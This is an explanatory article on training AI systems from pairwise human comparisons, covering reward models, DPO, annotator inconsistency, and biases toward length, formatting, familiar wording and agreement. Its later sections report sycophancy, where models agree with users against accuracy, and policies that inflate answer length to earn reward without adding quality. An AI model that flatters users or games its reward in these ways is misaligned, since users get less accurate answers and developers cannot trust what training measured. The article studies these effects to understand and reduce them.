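# Mis-specified human preferences and annotator bias in AI training from pairwise feedback

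## How comparisons become a training signal

Pairwise feedback is a judgement that one of two outputs of an AI system is better than the other. A person, called an annotator, reads a question and two draft answers and clicks on the better one. Developers collect many thousands of these choices and train the system to produce more of what annotators preferred. Annotators include paid contractors, experts and users of the product.

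Training on comparisons can go wrong in two ways. Annotator bias is a systematic tendency for labels to favour something other than what the feedback should measure, such as the length of an answer. Preference mis-specification is a mismatch between what people want and what the training procedure assumes their comparisons reveal, and it can arise even when every annotator is careful and honest. Both do more damage than bias in an opinion poll would, because training turns the annotators' choices into the system's objective.

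### Why developers ask for comparisons

Reinforcement learning improves a system by trial and error against a numerical reward. In a board game, the rules supply the reward, but nobody can write down a reward for most of what people want from a machine. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. A programmer would have to define success in terms of the robot's sensor readings, and a rough definition often produces behaviour that meets the definition but isn't what the programmer wanted. People can demonstrate some tasks instead. They cannot easily demonstrate how a many-jointed machine with no human shape should move, but they can usually recognise the right movement when they see it.

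One system showed people pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of simulated robots and Atari games, and asked which clip was better. People could also declare a tie. If they declined to compare the clips, the system discarded the pair. A simulated hopping robot learned to do backflips from 900 queries in less than an hour. People judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, because a network trained to predict their choices supplied the reward for the rest.

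Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons over scores because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons. In tests with computer-generated feedback, learning from comparisons worked much better than learning from true scores on the robotics tasks, but neither had a consistent lead on the Atari games. For language, the usual argument is that judging is far easier than writing, as Lambert puts it in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*. An annotator can pick the better of two poems without being able to write either.

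### From a prompt to a trained policy

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to a broad range of written instructions. Later work followed the approach they used to train the resulting models, called InstructGPT. They started with GPT-3, which had been trained to predict the next word of web text. About 40 contractors, hired through Upwork and Scale AI, wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on roughly 13,000 prompts with such answers. This gave them a base policy, which is the system's probability distribution over outputs (its policy) before preference training.

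The contractors then ranked between four and nine answers from the models for each of about 33,000 prompts, which gave between six and 36 pairs per prompt. The researchers used these pairs to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. In the last stage, the policy answered prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifted the policy towards higher scores, all without human involvement. Fitting a reward model and then training a policy against it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

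Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. But their labels were noisy. Contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. Reward models predicted the choices of the contractors whose labels they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of other contractors 69.6% of the time. The contractors also had to guess what customers meant, since they had not written most of the prompts themselves. Ouyang and colleagues asked them to put helpfulness to the user first when labeling for training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, "since this is what we really care about". The training labels therefore differed from the goal from the start, which the researchers openly acknowledged.

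### The formula that turns choices into scores

A click is not a number, and getting from one to the other takes an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives each output a score r and assumes that the probability of a choice depends only on the difference between two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

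Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Chess ratings work on the same principle, with a gap in rating points standing for a chance of winning. To fit the reward model, developers minimise the following quantity, averaged over all comparisons:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is large when the model scores the rejected answer above the chosen one, so training adjusts the model most on those pairs.

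Suppose that 75% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B. The best-fitting gap between their scores satisfies σ(gap) = 0.75, so e^gap = 0.75/0.25 = 3, and the gap is ln 3, about 1.10. An even split gives a gap of zero, and a 90% majority gives ln 9, about 2.20. The comparisons determine only the gap, so scores of 1.10 and 0 fit the data exactly as well as scores of 101.10 and 100. More generally, *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) states that comparisons fix the reward only up to a constant that may differ for every prompt. A high score therefore does not mean that an answer is good, because if both answers to a medical question are wrong, the less wrong one still wins its comparison.

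The label also doesn't record why the annotator preferred one response or by how much. An annotator may pick A for its accuracy, its tone or its neat headings, and the label is the same in each case. Some interfaces ask how much better the winner is. Lambert, a researcher who has trained open models with these methods, describes an early one at Anthropic in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. It had an eight-point scale, but the developers reduced the answers to a win or loss before training the reward model. The 1.10 in the example encodes the share of votes for A, not how strongly annotators preferred it. The same 75% would result if everyone mildly preferred A and sometimes chose B by mistake, or if a quarter of the annotators firmly and consistently preferred B.

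In practice, the training data doesn't show what share of people prefer one answer to another. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) contrasts two uses of the formula. A public leaderboard that ranked 130 chatbots had over 1.7 million comparisons, more than 26,000 per chatbot on average. In a reward model's training data, each answer typically appears in only one comparison, so the network has to infer the share by pooling across similar pairs. As a result, any feature that tends to go with winning can raise an answer's score, whether or not it has to do with quality.

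### Training against the score

A policy trained on the reward alone would wander off to outputs unlike anything the annotators saw, where the reward model's scores are unreliable. Christiano and colleagues had already met a version of this in the game of Pong. When they collected comparisons only at the beginning of training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless identical rallies. They kept fresh comparisons coming as the agent changed. Language-model developers usually add a penalty for leaving the base policy, and choose the policy π that maximises

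average reward − (1/η) × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π₀ is the base policy. The KL divergence is the average, over the outputs of π, of log(π/π₀). It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they separate. The number η is the optimisation pressure: a high η makes the penalty light. (Rafailov and colleagues write the weight on the penalty as β, so their β is 1/η.) The problem has an exact solution:

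π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × e^(η r(x, y)) / Z(x)

for prompt x and output y, with Z(x) a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Each output keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. If the base policy produced A and B equally often, the gap of ln 3 would make A three times as frequent as B at η = 1, and nine times as frequent at η = 2.

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, reaches the same target without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues turned the solution around so that it expresses the reward in terms of the policy: r = (1/η) log(π/π₀) + (1/η) log Z. The term with Z is impractical to compute, but it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two answers to the same prompt, so it cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

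loss = −log σ( (1/η) log[π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)] − (1/η) log[π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)] )

DPO training raises the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones, giving the most weight to pairs that the policy's implicit reward ranks wrongly. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did as well as the older procedure or better, and it is much simpler to run. But its loss uses the same formula for human choice, so it assumes just as much about people, and a biased set of pairs biases the policy directly.

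Best-of-N uses a reward model without changing the policy's parameters. The system draws N outputs from the base policy, scores them all and returns the one with the highest score. If no scores tie, the reward model scores the best of N draws above one further draw with probability N/(N+1), since each of the N+1 draws is equally likely to score highest. For N = 16, that is 94%. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this probability is in general at most N/(N+1), and that the KL divergence from the base policy is at most ln N − (N−1)/N, about 1.84 for N = 16. Earlier papers had treated the KL bound as the exact divergence, but the true value can be much smaller. If the base policy has only two equally likely outputs, for example, the divergence never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69, for any N.

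### Random noise and systematic bias

Annotators click too quickly, misread answers, and waver between answers that are nearly equal. These errors point in no particular direction, so they average out with more labels, and the harm is mainly the added expense rather than lost accuracy. Bias pushes labels in a consistent direction, so collecting more of them doesn't remove it.

Suppose answer B is slightly better than answer A, and annotators who judged on quality alone would choose A 48% of the time. But A is longer, and the actual annotators favor longer answers, so they choose A 53% of the time.

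| Number of labels | Share choosing A, quality only | Share choosing A, with the tilt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 43% to 53% | 48% to 58% |
| 10,000 | 47.5% to 48.5% | 52.5% to 53.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 47.95% to 48.05% | 52.95% to 53.05% |

A hundred labels are too few to show which answer people prefer. With ten thousand, the biased labels favor the answer people like less, and the result is six standard errors from an even split. Collecting a million labels only makes this mistake look more certain.

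Sun and colleagues showed that, under certain smoothness conditions, a neural reward model's predictions approach the true choice probabilities of the annotators who made the comparisons as more comparisons are collected. This convergence does not correct for annotator bias. If annotators are swayed by length and choose a response 53% of the time as a result, the model's prediction converges on 53%.

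One kind of noise also has an effect that more labels cannot remove, though it is milder than the effect of a systematic bias. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer completely at random 10% of the time. This would turn a 75% majority into 72.5% and shrink the fitted gap from 1.10 to 0.97. Every gap shrinks towards zero but none changes sign, so the ranking stays the same. Christiano and colleagues corrected for the effect by building the 10% into their formula. A developer can do the same for a systematic bias only after finding out that it exists and which answers it favours.

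### What human comparisons do now

InstructGPT's reward came from human comparisons, but by 2026 comparisons were one part of training among several. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces this change through published training recipes. In 2024, the open Tülu 3 recipe used written demonstrations, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks, for instance, whether a mathematical answer is correct. With DeepSeek R1, in January 2025, automatic checking became the main driver of training. DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra, both from 2026, go further and merge ten or more specialist models into one.

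Lambert describes preferences as what developers use when there is no right answer. A program can check a sum but not which explanation is clearer or which tone is kinder, and much of what an assistant writes for ordinary users has to be judged on qualities like these. The Olmo 3 recipe of December 2025 still includes a stage of training on preferences, called DPO, between the demonstrations and the verifiable rewards.

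An AI judge can make the comparisons in such a stage instead of people. Developers can also build pairs automatically by prompting a model once with an instruction such as "respond in all lowercase" and once without it, then marking the answer that follows the instruction as the winner. Other feedback comes from users. ChatGPT has shown people two answers side by side, other products collect a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer, and Midjourney, according to Lambert, fine-tunes its image generator on which of several pictures a user selects. Companies train models on this feedback for some products and only evaluate models with it for others.

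Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is not publicly known, and that as of 2026 no open model had been released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect them. He also reports that professional workforces produce the datasets for the most popular models, and that a smaller contract costs about $500,000, which is one reason new teams often use AI feedback instead. This account from one well-placed practitioner supports the view that human comparisons still matter where there is no standard to check answers against, but it does not show how much they shape any particular assistant.

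Whatever the source of the comparisons, what the system learns can diverge from what people want at four points. First, the label may reflect something other than quality, such as length, flattery or a hurried guess. Second, the choice model may lead to a wrong inference from an accurate label, because people do not choose as the Bradley–Terry formula assumes. Third, averaging assigns a single score to an answer that some annotators want and others reject. Fourth, if the score still contains errors, optimisation moves the policy towards outputs that the reward model overrates.

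## Whether a label records a real preference

A hurried guess and a considered judgement can produce the same label. Survey researchers met this problem long before AI developers did, because people usually answer a question even when they have no opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should find out whether annotators' answers reflect preferences at all before working out how to combine them.

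### Answers without a settled opinion

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people asked the same political questions months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. Many apparently had no opinion and answered anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues found a likely case in AI annotation. On three occasions, one person scored the same polite reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100, a spread that is hard to explain by any real opinion of the reply.

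Some answers reflect real considerations that people put together only when asked. The psychologist Paul Slovic called this the construction of preference in 1995. Part of the evidence comes from preference reversals, which he and Sarah Lichtenstein had described in 1971, in which people choose A over B but rate B higher on a scale. Framing also affects choices, so people respond differently to a 90% survival rate than to a 10% mortality rate, although the facts are identical. In AI annotation, one person gave a chatbot's neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model a score of 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. The answer could reasonably seem balanced or evasive, and the score probably depended on how it struck the annotator at the time.

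An annotator can also have a stable preference about something other than what the developer meant. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Suppose a user has just lost a job, and one answer lists benefits and deadlines while the other offers sympathy. Two annotators might choose differently and make the same choices every time, so asking them again would not expose the problem. Interviews or a statistical comparison of how different groups respond to the same items might expose it. If the instructions caused the split, the developer should rewrite them. Real disagreement about values, which a later section covers, calls for other methods.

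### How unstable annotators' scores are

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for these problems in two public datasets. PRISM contains people's scores for chatbot answers in conversation. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) contains harm scores, from 0 to 100, that 100 people gave to the same 150 requests to an AI system, not to the system's answers.

The researchers searched for pairs of similar items that the same annotator had scored, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent. Only 65 of the 136 PRISM pairs had both the same prompt and the same response, so in the others the annotator may have had a good reason to score the two items differently.

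In 44 cases the prompt, response and model were identical, yet the scores differed by 35 points on average. The researchers classed 25 of these cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as confusion about the task and one as a real but unsettled view. They based this sorting on their own judgement of whether anyone could hold a preference about the content. They also did not require the earlier conversation to be the same, although it can change what counts as a good reply. Because they selected cases with inconsistent scores, the 25 non-attitudes do not show how common non-attitudes are among all labels.

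PluriHarms has no repeated prompts, but the researchers considered three pairs of prompts to be equivalent requests in different words. On these, 16.7% of the paired scores differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a reworded version.

The averages help to separate noise from bias. For two requests about finding weaknesses in software, 22% of annotators gave scores more than 30 points apart, but the means were almost the same (48.2 and 49.3) because the individual differences cancelled out. For the two reactor requests, the means were 79.6 and 64.7, and adding more annotators would not remove that difference. However, a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and some annotators may have seen a real difference between "ignoring alarms" and suppressing an automatic shutdown.

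### What happens when inconsistent annotators are removed

Ghafouri and colleagues report in their abstract that filtering out highly inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm classification for 18.6% of prompts and shifts mean ratings by over 13 points on the 100-point scale, but their detailed analysis supports a smaller claim.

They first grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and gave each annotator a ratio for each theme:

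inconsistency = variance of the annotator's scores within the theme / expected variance in random sets of the annotator's scores

A ratio near 1 means the annotator's scores vary as much within a theme as across prompts picked at random. The researchers then split the annotators at the median. The more consistent half gave harm scores 13.19 points higher on average than the less consistent half. If the halves are equal in size, dropping the less consistent one would raise the overall mean by half that gap, or about 6.6 points.

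To classify each prompt, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators and took a majority vote on whether the harm score exceeded 50. The majority verdict changed for 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%) when they drew only from the more consistent half of annotators instead of from everyone, and for 11 prompts when they drew only from the less consistent half. These counts total 28 (18.7%), which may be where the headline figure comes from. The researchers give no count for a randomly chosen half, so it is unclear how many verdicts would have changed by chance.

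The ratio is also open to question because Li and colleagues deliberately chose prompts that range from benign to clearly harmful. An annotator who separates mild from serious requests within a theme will therefore have a higher ratio than one who scores the whole theme as dangerous. Some of the "inconsistent" annotators may have drawn finer distinctions, which would also help explain why they gave lower harm scores. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model, but they show that with five votes per prompt, the choice of annotators can determine the verdict. They also found that age, education, politics and other traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer could not easily screen for it in advance.

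### From scores to pairwise choices

Most of this evidence concerns scores, but reward models usually learn from choices between two answers. Choices should be steadier in one respect, because the annotator does not have to decide what a 70 means or remember how they used the scale last week. The annotator who gave the Kanye West answer 87 and then 54 might have preferred it to the same rival both times. But preference reversals show that people's choices do not always match their scores, and the rival answer can make an annotator focus on one quality over another.

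*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) provides a small but direct test of whether labels record real preferences. Participants compared two answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT, one written with access to personal memories and one without. Ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later and preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). The rate was 73.9% where they had first called an answer "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better". The slight preferences were so unstable that the researchers excluded them when training and testing their model. Judging answers to their own questions should have been easier for participants than it is for a contractor who has to guess what a stranger wanted.

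Another experiment tested whether annotators notice when someone changes their choice. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to pick the better of two AI answers and then justify the choice. On four trials per person, the justification page showed the rejected answer as the chosen one. Participants failed to notice 91% of the swaps. One person had chosen an answer that explained how the planet Venus came to be associated with Lucifer. When the page showed the other answer, they praised its statement about the planet's brightness as "specific and accurate". The experiment gives good reason to distrust the explanations annotators write after choosing, but it is weaker evidence against the choices themselves, because ordinary annotation records each choice as it was made.

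### How often annotators agree

Measured agreement between people depends heavily on whether ties count. *MindTailor* (2026) cites a 2023 comparison of chatbots by Zheng and colleagues in which people agreed far more often when ties were excluded. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) reports the same pattern among people comparing research ideas from AI systems. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead tested whether people's verdicts stayed the same when the two answers were swapped.

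| Source | Who is compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | Different contractors | 72.6% |
| Zheng and colleagues, cited in *MindTailor* | Different people | 63% with ties, 81% without |
| *Distill, Debate, Discover* | Different people | 44% exact, 90% without opposite verdicts |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | The same person after three days | 68% |
| Feng and colleagues | The same person with the order reversed, hard comparisons | 67% |

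In *Distill, Debate, Discover*, two people gave the same verdict less than half the time but picked opposite winners in only 10% of cases. Most of their disagreements were about whether there was a difference worth recording.

Some tasks produce much higher agreement. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine annotators scored 300 responses, and the average correlation between any two annotators was 0.967. Correlations that high are easier to reach when the responses range from plainly good to plainly bad. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two responses were, and their ratings correlated at 0.69 for form but only 0.45 for meaning. Yet individual annotators were very consistent when they rated the same pair again after a long delay and in reverse order, so low agreement between people doesn't mean that each person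 is answering at random.

If annotators answer independently, two people cannot agree with each other more often than they agree, on average, with their own earlier answers to the same pairs. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so they probably agreed with themselves at least that often on the same pairs. The 68% self-agreement among ten volunteers in the table therefore does not apply to all annotation.

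### Order, ties, haste and strain

In an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson, which Wu recounts, people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned position as a reason. Feng and colleagues found that people's verdicts on AI answers were inconsistent in 33% of hard comparisons when the order changed. Their measure also counts ordinary inconsistency and changes between a win and a tie, so the effect of position alone must be smaller. If a developer places answers at random, a preference for one side becomes noise, because each answer benefits equally often. But if the interface always shows the newer model's answer on the right, a preference for the right biases the labels in that model's favour.

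Forced choice creates labels even where people see no difference. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants could call two answers "about the same", and did so in 148 of 821 judgements (18%). Without that option, each of these judgements would have been recorded as a win for one answer. If people had chosen at random, the wins would cancel out over many labels, but if they had picked the longer answer, the reward model would learn to value length.

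Careful comparison also takes time. Feng and colleagues timed 20 graduate-level researchers, who took an average of 7.3 minutes for an easy comparison and 10.4 for a hard one. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* had about half an hour for up to 15 pairs, or roughly two minutes each. The tasks differed, and the timings don't show how much rushing changes people's choices. But they suggest that paid annotators often have little time to check their answers.

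Long exposure to distressing material might change what annotators prefer. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that people under sustained strain may come to favour answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional validation. They model the effect as follows, where p₀ is the normal probability of choosing an answer, f is the share of labels that strained annotators give, and δ is the change that strain causes:

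observed probability = p₀ + f × δ

If strain affects 20% of labels and raises the chance of choosing the validating answer by 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53% to 47% in favor of that answer, and the fitted reward gap rises from zero to 0.12. Annotators who share a vendor, a schedule and a stream of material may also shift together, in which case a thousand of them would provide much less evidence than a thousand independent annotators.

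These values are illustrations. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a test and do not report an effect. Most evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderators, and there is little direct evidence about people who rank AI answers. The most direct of the paper's five predictions is that the preference for validating answers grows with exposure. Checking it would require annotators' records that only companies hold. The planned pilot would measure the emotional style of three successive versions of the open model Tülu 3. It could show whether the measurements work, but not whether strain caused any difference, particularly because GPT-4o, not human annotators, rated the model's new preference pairs.

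### What an unstable choice is still worth

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons are between a clearly better and a clearly worse answer, and that annotators probably have stable preferences about those. They also accept that someone who chooses answer A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for it, which developers can reasonably use, as the Bradley–Terry model does.

Whether real labels are like this is harder to establish. If an annotator picks the favoured answer with probability p on each occasion, independently, the chance of making the same choice twice is

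p² + (1 − p)²

For p = 0.8 this gives 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, the rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. If p is 0.8 for every pair, every label carries useful information. But the rate would also be 68% if annotators had firm preferences on 36% of pairs and chose at random on the other 64%, since 0.36 + 0.32 = 0.68, and then nearly two thirds of the labels would carry no useful information. One repeat per pair is not enough to distinguish these cases, but several repeats could be.

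Random labels mainly waste money. Consistent errors on close pairs do more harm, as Wu found by reversing 30% of the labels in a public dataset and training reward models on the result. One model changed its preference on 23% of pairs when he reversed the labels on the pairs with the clearest winners, and on 40% when he reversed those on the closest pairs. Reversing all of these close labels is a harsher test than ordinary indecision, which would reverse only about half of them and in no particular direction. It is closer to what happens when annotators who cannot tell which answer is better all rely on the same cue.

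Close pairs are also common in current practice because developers often compare several outputs of one capable model. Feng and colleagues built their hard comparisons this way to imitate reinforcement learning. The argument that most comparisons have an obvious winner is therefore most convincing for comparisons between strong and weak models, and less convincing for the fine distinctions that developers of a strong model need annotators to make.

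## Length, style and agreement: what annotators reward by mistake

A surface feature such as length or layout can earn reward because undecided annotators all use it as a cue. It can also earn reward when annotators judge perfectly, because better answers tend to have it. The labels look alike in both cases.

### How length earns reward when only quality counts

Suppose that developers collect 1,000 comparisons, each between a good answer and a poor one, and that annotators choose the good one every time without regard to length. Good answers often need room for an explanation, so 70% of them are long, against 40% of the poor ones. If the two lengths in a pair are independent, the comparisons divide like this:

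| Good answer (chosen) | Poor answer (rejected) | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Long | Short | 420 |
| Long | Long | 280 |
| Short | Short | 180 |
| Short | Long | 120 |

The answers differ in length in 540 pairs, and the longer one wins 420 of them, or 78%. A reward model that measured only length would score the longer answer higher by ln(420/120), or about 1.25.

A reward model that recognised quality perfectly would have no use for length, because quality already explains every choice. Real reward models recognise it imperfectly. Suppose that the other evidence in the text points to the good answer in 75% of pairs, whatever the lengths. That evidence is worth ln 3, about 1.10, and the best-fitting model adds the two together:

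gap = ±1.10 (other evidence) + 1.25 if the first answer is longer, − 1.25 if it is shorter, 0 if the lengths match

The model now correctly ranks all 420 pairs with a long winner and a short loser, and 345 (75%) of the 460 pairs of equal length. It gets all 120 pairs with a short winner and a long loser wrong, even where the other evidence is right, because 1.10 is less than 1.25. In total it ranks 765 pairs correctly, compared with 750 if it ignored length.

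Using length therefore makes the reward model more accurate on this data, and training it on ten times as many comparisons would lead to the same weights. Once training pushes a policy to add words without adding quality, length no longer indicates quality but still earns reward.

### Length

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of the improvement from RLHF came from length. The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models on three datasets. Annotators labelled the first, WebGPT, which contains long answers to general questions. The labels for the second came from upvotes on a technical forum, and those for the third, a set of conversations, came from an automatic procedure.

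On WebGPT, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words) during RLHF. The researchers sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each bin. Gains within bins made up 2% of the total reward gain on WebGPT, 27% on the conversations and 53% on the technical questions. The rest came from a shift towards longer answers. The 2% is less certain because few WebGPT answers from before and after training had similar lengths, but the share was still only 15% when a heavier penalty kept the policy closer to its starting point.

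Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded an answer only for being close to a target length. On WebGPT, AI judges preferred the resulting answers to those from before RLHF 56% of the time, against 58% when the real reward model was used. Any preference the judges had for length cannot fully explain this result, because picking the longest of eight sampled answers produced longer answers than training on the formula did (141 tokens against 118), yet these won only 48% of the time. The researchers suspect that the penalty for moving away from the base policy prevented repetitive padding, so the policy had to lengthen its answers by making them more descriptive.

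All three datasets favoured longer answers only slightly, but the WebGPT reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. Balancing the data so that longer answers did not win more often reduced the correlation to −0.13. It also reduced accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, which is hardly better than guessing. This reward model had apparently learned mostly to favour length.

Those models are old and small, but human choices show the same pattern in larger datasets. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) examined nearly 50,000 comparisons by users of Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing chatbots. The chosen answers averaged 192 words and the rejected ones 160. This gap alone does not show that users were biased, because the longer answers may have been better.

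In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two. They used a language model to make answers wordier, then to rewrite the wordy versions as plain ones. They compared the two rewrites with each other rather than with the original, so that side effects of rewriting, such as tidier grammar, would appear in both. For each of five features, including length, three annotators judged each of 100 pairs. The researchers also tested four reward models and three commercial AI judges.

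The models preferred the wordier version in 60.1% of cases. Across all five features, people slightly disliked the feature when they saw it in isolation (its presence had a correlation of −0.12 with their choices), while a strong reward model had learned to favour it (+0.36).

### Lists, bold type and emojis

Formatting is easier to isolate than length, because a researcher can delete it and leave the words in place. For each formatting pattern, such as bold type, Zhang and colleagues paired 200 answers that contained it with copies that had it removed. A judge unaffected by the pattern would choose each version half the time. GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with bold type in 89.5% of cases, the version with emojis in 87% and the version with a list in 76%. Four of the six open models tested chose the version with bold type in more than 95% of pairs.

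The direction of the bias varied. One reward model chose the version with emojis only 15% of the time. Chatbot Arena users tended to choose answers with bold type, lists and exclamation marks, but unlike GPT-4 they had no preference for emojis or links. Developers who replace human annotators with an AI judge may therefore end up with stronger formatting biases.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how much biased data it takes to create such a preference. They removed every example containing a list from a training set, and the resulting reward model preferred lists 51% of the time. Then they added a few pairs in which the answer with the list always won:

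| Biased pairs added | Reward model's preference for lists |
|---|---|
| None | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | 79.5% |

The smallest addition was at most about 100 pairs. This was enough partly because the remaining data contained no lists, whereas an ordinary dataset would include some pairs in which the answer with a list lost. But the experiment shows that a reward model can learn a strong preference from labels that a developer checking a random sample would probably never see.

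People and reward models largely agree about lists. Bharadwaj and colleagues looked at 2,500 comparisons used to train their four reward models and found that when only one answer had a list or similar structure, it won 65.5% of the time. On the rewritten pairs, the models chose the structured version 89.5% of the time, and people chose it at a similar rate. The models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of these pairs, the lowest rate for any of the five features. People who compare short answers to factual questions seem to like lists for their own sake.

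### Familiar wording

Psychologists have long found that people like things more after repeated exposure, and that text which is easy to process seems truer. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that annotators therefore favour conventional answers, a tendency they call typicality bias. They measured how typical an answer is by the probability that a base model, trained only to predict text, assigns to it. Their model of the reward is

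r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π₀(y | x) + noise

where α is the weight on typicality. If α is zero, familiar wording earns nothing.

To estimate α, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which annotators rated answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs of equally correct answers to the same prompt and tested whether typicality predicted which answer was rated more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. An answer's chance of being rated more helpful was 17 to 19 percentage points higher when the difference in typicality was one standard deviation above average than when it was one below.

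In four more datasets, the preferred answer was also the more typical one in 52% to 62% of pairs, depending on the dataset and the base model. These results are weaker evidence about human preferences, because GPT-4 labelled one of the datasets and another mixed human and automatic labels. They also lack the control for correctness.

Two equally correct answers can still differ in quality. A conventional explanation may be clearer, and clarity is a legitimate part of helpfulness. Some of the effect that Zhang and colleagues attribute to bias could therefore come from annotators rewarding clearer prose.

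The researchers use their formula to explain why trained assistants often give nearly identical answers when asked repeatedly for a joke or a story. Putting this reward into the solution for the best policy gives

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x)^(1 + αη) × e^(η r_true(x, y))

If two jokes are equally good, the second factor is the same for both, so only the exponent changes their relative frequency. Suppose the base policy produces one joke three times as often as the other. With αη = 1, the exponent is 2, and the trained policy produces that joke nine times as often as the other.

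However, the measured α can't be used directly in this formula, because the researchers calculated typicality per token and the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. For an answer of 100 tokens, an α of 0.57 per token corresponds to about 0.0057 for the whole answer, and even at η = 10 the exponent would be only 1.06. There is good evidence that the labels are biased, but weaker evidence that this bias accounts for much of the loss of variety.

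Other evidence also points to more than one cause. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models produce more varied text than the human writing they should match. It also cites work in which some model families lost most of their variety while learning from written demonstrations, before any training on comparisons.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering the user where accuracy or sound judgement calls for something else. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested whether human comparisons encourage it. They took 15,000 pairs from a public Anthropic dataset in which annotators had chosen the more helpful answer. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as whether one was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's beliefs.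 The researchers then predicted the annotators' choices from these features:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is 1 if A has more of the feature, −1 if B does, and 0 if there is no difference. Each α is the weight of that feature with the others held constant. This formula predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs set aside for testing, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

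Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of a response winning, though not the best in every version of the analysis. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed the probability of winning by more than about six percentage points, for example from 50% to 56%. Truthful answers were also more likely to win.

Agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophancy. The formula controls for truthfulness, but only as GPT-4 judged it. If GPT-4 missed some errors, and answers that agreed with users contained fewer of those errors, the formula would count part of the effect of accuracy as an effect of agreement, as happened with length in the table of counts.

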